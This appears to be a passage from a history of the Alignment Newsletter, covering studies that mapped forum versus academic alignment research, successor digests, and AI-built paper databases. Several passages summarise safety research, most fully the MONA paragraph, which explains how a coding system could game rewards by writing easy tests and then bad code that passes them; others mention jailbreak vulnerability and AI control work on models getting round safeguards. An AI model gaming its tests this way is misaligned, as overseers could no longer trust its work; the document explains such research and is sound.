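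The drop may partly reflect technical research spreading to other institutions. Subtracting the table's first row from the second leaves 19 papers from outside the safety organizations in 2019 and 32 in 2020, though the compilers had no systematic way to find papers from outside their 17 organizations.

In a comment, one of the database's compilers broke down its 358 web items by source. The Alignment Forum accounted for 106, LessWrong for 38 and the EA Forum for 17, so forum posts made up 45 percent of the web content and about 17 percent of the whole collection. The compiler also noted that these posts don't collect citations on Google Scholar. The database has citation counts for nearly all of its papers but nothing comparable for posts, and the compilers thought they might have to use votes and numbers of comments instead. Votes come from the forums' own users, so they wouldn't measure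 whether a post had reached academics.

### The summaries in a search engine

Riedel and Deibel had noticed some interest in a single place for short summaries and assessments of the most important papers. In August 2021 Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on forecasting and evaluation, released a website close to this, called AI Safety Papers. Users could search the database there, and the newsletter's summary appeared next to each item it had covered. Gooen had to write code to convert the linking tags that Shah typed into his summaries.

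Shah told newsletter readers that they might prefer the site to his spreadsheet for searching past issues. He also asked that the site stop calling the summaries "Shah blurbs", because other people had written some of them, and that it link each summary to the issue it came from. Without the link, readers couldn't see the opinions or understand references to "the previous summary".

On a first visit to the site, one researcher found the newsletter summary beside a paper "really great", because Google Scholar offers so little commentary on individual papers. But a search on the researcher's own current topic found nothing of interest, and a well-known OpenAI post was missing. The researcher didn't expect to use the site again. Gooen used the site to judge how promising a researcher or institution seemed, relying heavily on the summaries. Another commenter was glad to see Alignment Forum posts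 in the collection and planned to recommend the site to newcomers.

This is good evidence that people reused the summaries and that they were still useful outside the emails, but weak evidence of exchange between forum and academic research. Gooen built the site in a few weeks for a small community and announced it on LessWrong, so an academic who didn't visit the forums was unlikely to hear about it. When the site was released, its data already ended in December 2020, and later visitors asked for newer papers but didn't get them.

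### A map of the field in 2022

The most ambitious use of the newsletter's data came from Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected writing on alignment from many sources, including 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv papers and 420 newsletter summaries. They then looked for subfields among the posts and papers, using only the text:

1. They took the title and abstract of each item. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
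2. A language model called SPECTER turned each text into a list of 768 numbers. It gives similar lists to documents on related subjects.
3. A method called k-means sorted the lists into five groups. It places five center points, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its documents, and repeats this until the groups settle.

Another method, UMAP, compressed the 768 numbers to two so that the documents could be drawn on a map. The researchers named the groups after looking at who wrote most in each:

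| Subfield | Articles | Usual channel | Most frequent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment (systems that act, usually trained by reward) | 567 | arXiv | Sergey Levine, 55 |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong, 154 |
| Tool alignment (mostly language models) | 593 | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt, 20 |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo, 21 |
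| Value alignment | 670 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong, 54 |

The groups add up to 3,201 articles, more than the 2,845 in the two sources, so the figures should be treated as approximate. Still, theoretical work clearly tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. The five most frequent authors on alignment foundations wrote up to 45 percent of the articles in that group, compared with 29 percent for agent alignment. These findings fit the spreadsheet sample, where agent foundations work came almost entirely from the forums. They also suggest that the newsletter had the most to offer academics in the area Shah found hardest to explain.

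However, the separation may be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers acknowledged that format could affect the grouping, because the opening paragraphs of a blog post don't read like an abstract. They also found no sharp border between posts and papers on the map. The similarity of two texts doesn't show whether their authors knew of one another's work.

### How the newsletter shaped the count

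The number of arXiv papers in the collection seemed to collapse after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cite, and applied it to every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section. Adding the 4,621 papers it identified made the number of arXiv papers grow as fast as the number of forum posts, and partly filled the gap on the map between foundations and agent alignment.

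The Forum had three times as many articles as arXiv before this change and fewer than half as many after it. Neither ratio is reliable. The classifier scored 0.75 on a standard measure, which means it would rank a random alignment paper above a random other paper three times out of four. A classifier that makes this many mistakes will probably let in many irrelevant papers when it searches a whole section of arXiv. Whether alignment research happened mostly on the forums therefore depends on what one counts as alignment research.

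The collapse isn't independent support for the drop in the 2020 bibliography, because Kirchner and colleagues started from that bibliography and added to it, partly with papers that the newsletter had mentioned. The same gaps could easily have passed from one collection to the other. Nobody can use this collection to check how much of the academic literature Shah covered, either, since some papers are in it only because he chose them. His preference for work that fitted his own views may also have affected the map.

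The researchers otherwise made little use of the newsletter in their analysis. They matched the 420 summaries with the original articles and published them with the rest of the data, but left them out of the grouping. They also seem to have left out the cross-posted issues. Shah had posted well over 100 of these on the Alignment Forum, but he isn't among the six authors they named as having more than 60 articles.

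StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, a later collection of writing on alignment, cites the 2022 study. In 2026, the creator of the database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* was using the StampyAI collection as a starting point for adding forum posts.

### The missing citation study

No citation study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured exchange between the forums and academic research. In the closest one, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half on AI safety and half on AI ethics, to see how the two fields dealt with each other. They noted, citing the 2022 map, that recent safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts. They added preprints to their collection but did not analyze forum posts as a separate group.

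Their method is more informative than counting citations. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both. A paper that only cited the other field in passing got a 2 for engagement. The scores classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 59 tried to connect the two fields, 72 kept to their own field's concerns while acknowledging the other field, and 32 were hostile.

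The 95.4 percent includes many technical papers that had no reason to discuss the other field, so it overstates the hostility or indifference between them. Still, substantial engagement appears to be rare even when both groups write papers that search engines index. Forum posts are harder to find, so academic papers probably engage with them even less often. Researchers could test this by scoring how much papers engage with earlier forum posts and how much posts engage with earlier papers. To estimate the newsletter's effect, they would also have to compare the posts and papers Shah summarized with similar ones he left out.

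## What was lost: the newsletter compared with what followed

### The last two issues

The newsletter ended without an announcement. In early July 2022, after more than five months of silence, Rohin Shah sent issue 172, which contained no summaries of research. He said he had been very busy and had lost motivation. He listed things he should have advertised earlier that were still open: a survey, two contests and many job openings, several at universities. One contest offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks that language models get worse at as they get larger. Shah still explained why this mattered for alignment. Developers train these models to predict the next word, so on such a task, a model that gets better at prediction gets worse at what people want from it.

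He wrote that he intended to start again but couldn't realistically commit to a weekly schedule. Issue 173, the last, came out on 21 July with full-length summaries of DeepMind's language model papers.

Other people were slow to notice that the newsletter had stopped. Nearly a year later, Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, still introduced Shah as someone who "regularly" summarized papers in his newsletter, and gave their audience a link to sign up. A June 2025 copy of the EA Forum's page on the newsletter still describes him as running it. However, Lizka (2023), in *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, listed it in a footnote among inactive newsletters.

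Shah doesn't seem to have explained why the newsletter ended. Neither he nor Wiblin mentioned it in a long 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The most likely cause is his job. By June 2023 he was leading one of DeepMind's two safety-focused teams, managing several people and advising on many projects. He said then that he expected to have most of his impact by advising an AI company, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. This work still involved judging alignment research, but for colleagues instead of subscribers. In the 2026 interview, he didn't mention summarizing research when he named the two things he would most want to do if he had to change careers, which were rating AI companies on safety and helping AI governance keep up with faster technical progress.

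Something similar happened to a series of human-written summaries of EA Forum and LessWrong posts, which paused when their writer changed jobs. The notice, *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries*, estimated that the break would last four to six months. It listed several alternatives, including a service that uses text-to-speech to read popular posts aloud.

### Publications that did part of the same work

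Nobody took over the newsletter, but several publications covered parts of what it did. Dan Hendrycks, who used to write summaries on robustness for Shah, and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publish the *ML Safety Newsletter*, which started before Shah's newsletter stopped. Filan's respondents were already rating it in the summer of 2022. Its summaries explain new machine learning papers in some detail. One describes a test called ART, in which leading language models proved consistently vulnerable to attacks on sensitive systems and information, almost regardless of their size. The summary concludes that larger models are unlikely to fix the problem. Shah would have put a conclusion like this in a signed opinion if it was his own, so readers knew it was his.

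Lizka's footnote also lists the *ML Safety Newsletter* as inactive, but its nineteenth issue came out in March 2026. So a newsletter can come back after people have given up on it, though four years is a long gap.

The same nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, also publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which requires no technical background. It comes out about once a fortnight and reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026. The autumn issues were mostly about elections, lawsuits, company agreements and diplomacy, with an occasional technical report. The center refers readers who want technical research to the *ML Safety Newsletter*, whereas Shah had tried to write for both experts and reasonably determined outsiders in one email.

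Quintin Pope's paper roundups were closer to Shah's project. Pope began posting them on the forums in 2022, after issue 173. He copied papers' abstracts and added comments on how they related to alignment, which took much less work than writing summaries. Forum readers liked them. *Newsletters* (Multicore and Shah, 2020), the Alignment Forum's page for such posts, lists the first roundup with 41 points and issue 173 with 21. On LessWrong, the first roundup has 122 points and Shah's most popular issue has 70, though the site had more readers by the time Pope posted. Pope called the first two roundups "week 1" and "week 2" but dropped the weeks from the titles of the next two. The series seems to have ended.

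Apart Research, an organization that runs AI safety hackathons, sent out updates that explained recent papers. In the spring of 2023, its writers covered a mathematical argument by Wolf, Wies and others that if a language model has any probability of producing bad output, some prompt will bring it out, and better training only makes that prompt longer. Shah used to explain results like this in the Alignment Newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 31 issues of the Apart Research updates, the last about three years old. By June 2023, a commenter on Lizka's list suspected they were on hiatus.

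Two more recent digests have lasted longer, and their writers both work at AI companies. Gasteiger (2025), a member of Anthropic's alignment team, publishes a monthly selection of favorite papers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) opens with the main results in a sentence each. One is that text about AI in the training data can make a model behave worse, while adding invented documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned behavior from 45 to 9 percent. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, covers new preprints about once a week and keeps a full list of them. According to Reletter's *AI Safety Papers*, his newsletter had reached 62 issues around April 2026. (It has no connection with the website of the same name that Gooen built from Shah's summaries.)

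SaferAI, an organization that works on managing AI risks, used a language model instead of a person to summarize papers for its *SaferAI Roundup*, a fortnightly email listed in Reletter's *Navigating AI Risks*. People chose the two or three papers in each issue and lightly edited the summaries. SaferAI stopped after at least eight issues because the format was "not bringing that much value" to readers.

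| Publication | Papers | Forum posts | Explains the work | Editor's opinion | Archive | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Newsletter* | yes | yes | yes | yes, signed and separate | searchable spreadsheet | no, last issue July 2022 |
| *ML Safety Newsletter* | yes | little sign | yes | mixed into summaries | back issues | yes, as of March 2026 |
| Pope's roundups | yes | little sign | through authors' abstracts | yes | back issues | apparently not |
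| Apart Research's updates | yes | apparently some | yes | little sign | back issues | no, last issue 2023 |
| *AI Safety Newsletter* | some | little sign | yes, for lay readers | little sign | back issues | yes, as of November 2026 |
| *SaferAI Roundup* | yes | no | yes, by machine | no | back issues | no |
| Gasteiger's highlights | yes | little sign | yes | mostly through selection | back issues | yes, as of January 2026 |
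| Dotiwalla's *AI Safety Papers* | yes | no | briefly | little sign | list of all papers | yes, as of April 2026 |

Subscribers who read Shah's newsletter for academic papers can now choose between several digests. Those who wanted papers and forum posts together, with a separate opinion on each, have no obvious replacement. Pope and Gasteiger both posted their selections on the forums, bringing papers to forum readers as Shah did. None of these publications seems intended to explain forum posts to academics, which is where Shah had the most to add.

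Independence is harder to compare. Gasteiger's January highlights lead with a method for detecting attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The method takes little compute, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use it. Readers may wonder whether somebody outside those companies would have put it first, but the same question applies to Shah, who led his last issue with two papers from his employer.

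### What language models replaced

The most ambitious attempt to automate the sorting and summarizing dates from early 2026. A former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety had Claude, Anthropic's language model, build a database of papers written since 2020. The selection had three steps:

1. Claude searched for safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350.
2. The creator collected every paper that cited at least three of those 350, about 8,000 in all.
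3. Claude picked out about 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety, then read, summarized and tagged them.

The database held close to 4,000 papers when the creator announced it. A cheaper version of Claude did about 70 percent of the work.

This method works badly for blog posts. A post can pass the second step only if a citation index records what it cites, and these indexes mostly cover papers. Claude's first search had found a couple of posts, but the creator knew there were many more and couldn't think of a systematic way to find them. In the comments, one reader asked about LessWrong posts, and another noticed that Distill, an online journal with influential work on how neural networks function, was missing. The creator also warned that the result depended on the initial 350 papers and probably had gaps in 2020 and 2021.

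The method also misses research that matters for alignment but isn't about it. A filter for safety papers would probably reject DeepMind's paper on training budgets, which Shah included in issue 173 because it bears on forecasts of powerful AI. A language model could make that connection if asked, but the filter would remove the paper before anyone could ask.

As an archive, though, the database does things that Shah's spreadsheet didn't. Its creator had been frustrated that useful datasets were hidden in little-known papers, and used the database to find some for another project. The main intended reader is an AI model, which is given a problem, goes through the short entries for all the papers and decides which are worth reading in full. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* in 2019, Shah expected his spreadsheet to be much more useful to him than to others, because he had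 read more than most researchers and the categories made intuitive sense to him. Two years later, in the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, he encouraged readers to consider using it as their main way into the newsletter. A model that can search thousands of entries for a stranger's question solves much of the problem he described in 2019.

Language models can also replace many of the short summaries that Shah called advertisements, and some of the explanations. This could help academics more than forum readers. A newcomer to the post on eleven proposals for building safe AI can paste it into a chat window and ask what "relaxed adversarial training" means, instead of following Shah's links to earlier issues. But they first have to find the post and have some reason to think it is worth reading.

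The failure of the *SaferAI Roundup* fits this picture. If anyone can get a summary of a paper on demand, an email with two or three more isn't worth much. The Roundup was only one small experiment, with models that are now out of date, and a better choice of papers might have kept its readers. Still, people chose those papers, and that didn't make up for the lack of an opinion or a closer explanation.

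Machine judgments of quality are a weaker substitute for the newsletter's. Claude scored every paper in the database for novelty, applicability and computing requirements, but the creator advised people not to rely heavily on the scores. The creator also thought most of the papers weren't substantive, and blamed this on academics' need to publish new work that others would cite. Readers who agree will find a short list from someone they trust more useful than a complete one.

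### The case that readers lost something

Shah has since described a problem that a widely read newsletter might solve. He told 80,000 Hours that research tends to spread through the safety community by word of mouth, and that his team at DeepMind, historically based in London, was less connected than researchers around San Francisco. He often asked people in policy and governance what they used DeepMind's safety reports for. Some said they valued the details about how the company tests its models, but most of those people had never heard of the papers that give more of these details.

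Shah and Wiblin discussed one neglected paper at length, on a training method called MONA. Suppose a developer rewards an AI system for code that passes its tests, and the system also writes the tests. It can learn to write easy tests and then bad code that passes them. Neither step would earn the reward alone, and a supervisor might not spot the trick. With MONA, the developer rewards each step only for how good it looks to an overseer at the time. The system is rewarded for the tests before it writes the code, so it gains nothing later by having made them easy. The drawback is that it also has less reason to make a brilliant move that the overseer doesn't understand. The idea was old, but Shah said that as far as he knew nobody had shown experimentally that it worked with language models.

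Wiblin couldn't understand why the paper hadn't attracted more attention. Shah isn't neutral on this, since researchers usually think their papers deserve more readers. But digests of new safety papers already existed by the time of the interview, and a good paper from a major company still seemed obscure to both men. A list that many researchers read, and expect their colleagues to have read, may draw attention to a paper in a way that several smaller lists can't. If Shah had still been writing the newsletter, he could have explained the paper there.

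Personalized feeds are moving readers further from a common reading list. One website offers such a feed for AI safety research. It mixes papers, podcast episodes and other people's newsletters, and summarizes most items in a sentence or two. This is convenient, and it puts formal and informal work side by side as Shah's newsletter did. But two people with different feeds can't assume they have seen the same things.

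Readers may also have lost a judge whose views they knew. In the 2026 interview, Shah complained that academic incentives favor complicated methods and "poorly tuned baselines". A baseline is the existing method against which researchers compare their new one. If they spend a month adjusting the new method and an afternoon on the old one, the new method will look better than it is. This can happen unintentionally, and other people often can't detect it from the paper. A summary based only on the text, whether written by a person or a machine, will then repeat the exaggerated result, but someone who has worked on similar problems might be suspicious of it.

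Shah clearly still believes in this kind of judge. His favorite scorecard for AI companies is AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs alone, part-time. He praised Stein-Perlman for reading long company documents down to individual sentences, and said he believed at least some of the conclusions, which wasn't usually true of other scorecards. He wasn't sure the scorecard was having a useful effect yet.

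However, Shah's rule against strong criticism kept his harshest judgments out of the public newsletter, so subscribers might not have learned about a poorly tuned baseline even if he had suspected one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly roundups of AI news, takes the opposite approach. After DeepMind released its Gemini 3 Pro model, he accused the company of obscuring inconvenient results in its safety report. For instance, the report compared how persuasive different models were without giving absolute levels. Wiblin put the criticisms to Shah, who defended the report point by point. Shah said that another team had run the persuasion tests, that he was confident they hadn't tried to hide anything, and that he expected them to publish more detail. Listeners could hear both sides, which Shah's rule had made less likely in the newsletter. Mowshowitz covers much more than research, so he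 hasn't replaced Shah, but his readers get franker criticism than Shah's subscribers did.

### What growth would have ended anyway

By 2026, nobody could have covered the field as Shah tried to in 2018. The Guardrail (2026), a weekly digest of AI safety research, chose ten papers out of 664 in one week of January and ten out of 731 the week before. At Shah's old speed of about five minutes an item, sorting through those papers would have taken him about 55 and 61 hours respectively, each several times what he used to spend on a whole issue.

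Those totals probably include many papers that Shah would have ignored. The Claude-built database has averaged about a dozen papers a week since 2020, though it has more from recent years. The difference between a dozen and 664 is too large for growth to explain, so The Guardrail must be using a much looser definition of a relevant paper. With a strict definition, one person could still sort the papers, but couldn't explain all the relevant ones.

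Shah had reached this limit by 2019, when he asked for contributors to help with his backlog. By 2021 he had also narrowed his selection, so subscribers who wanted an overview of the field had lost it well before July 2022. Few of the paid alignment researchers in Filan's survey had used the newsletter, which suggests that the shared reading list was disappearing too. If Shah had kept writing, he would have been one respected voice among many in a larger field.

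Many readers also gained from specialization. Lizka's list includes separate newsletters on Chinese AI, EU law, autonomous weapons and AI policy, subjects that Shah covered lightly if at all. There are now so many sources that Robertson, in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, announced a web page that sorts recommended ones into eight formats, from books to YouTube channels. Arb Research now produces something like the yearly summary that one of Shah's readers had wished for. Its review of technical AI safety in 2025 covers the main research agendas and lists the papers in a spreadsheet, though the reviewers admitted that it was "too long to read". But specialized sources are less useful to academics who have never heard of the forums and so don't know what to look for.

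It is less clear that Shah would have kept covering forum theory. He told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that much of the conceptual work on the Alignment Forum wouldn't change his mind much. The work might be right, but he expected there to be counterarguments he hadn't thought of. He made an exception for a few arguments, including a general form of the point Hubinger and colleagues had made with red doors. Developers who use the right reward function can't assume that the network is pursuing it if a different one would have produced exactly the same network.

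Shah found this argument strong, but he thought many machine learning researchers would still ask for an experiment. If he was right, there was a limit to how far better summaries of forum posts could persuade academics. Experiments by Langosco and colleagues, for example, brought goal misgeneralization to a machine learning conference. Experiments seem to persuade people inside AI companies too. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to DeepMind, Shah named papers, above all Redwood Research's first paper on AI control, which tests whether safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to get round them. More alignment researchers now publish experiments as papers, so academics have less need for someone to translate forum posts.

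Some of the practices that ended with the newsletter in 2022 depended little on the size of the field. An editor could still cover ten items a month, mixing papers with posts, keeping opinions separate from summaries and letting authors correct the drafts, even if thousands of other items went unread. Choosing those ten is harder in a larger field, but also more valuable. None of the later newsletters seems to have combined these practices.
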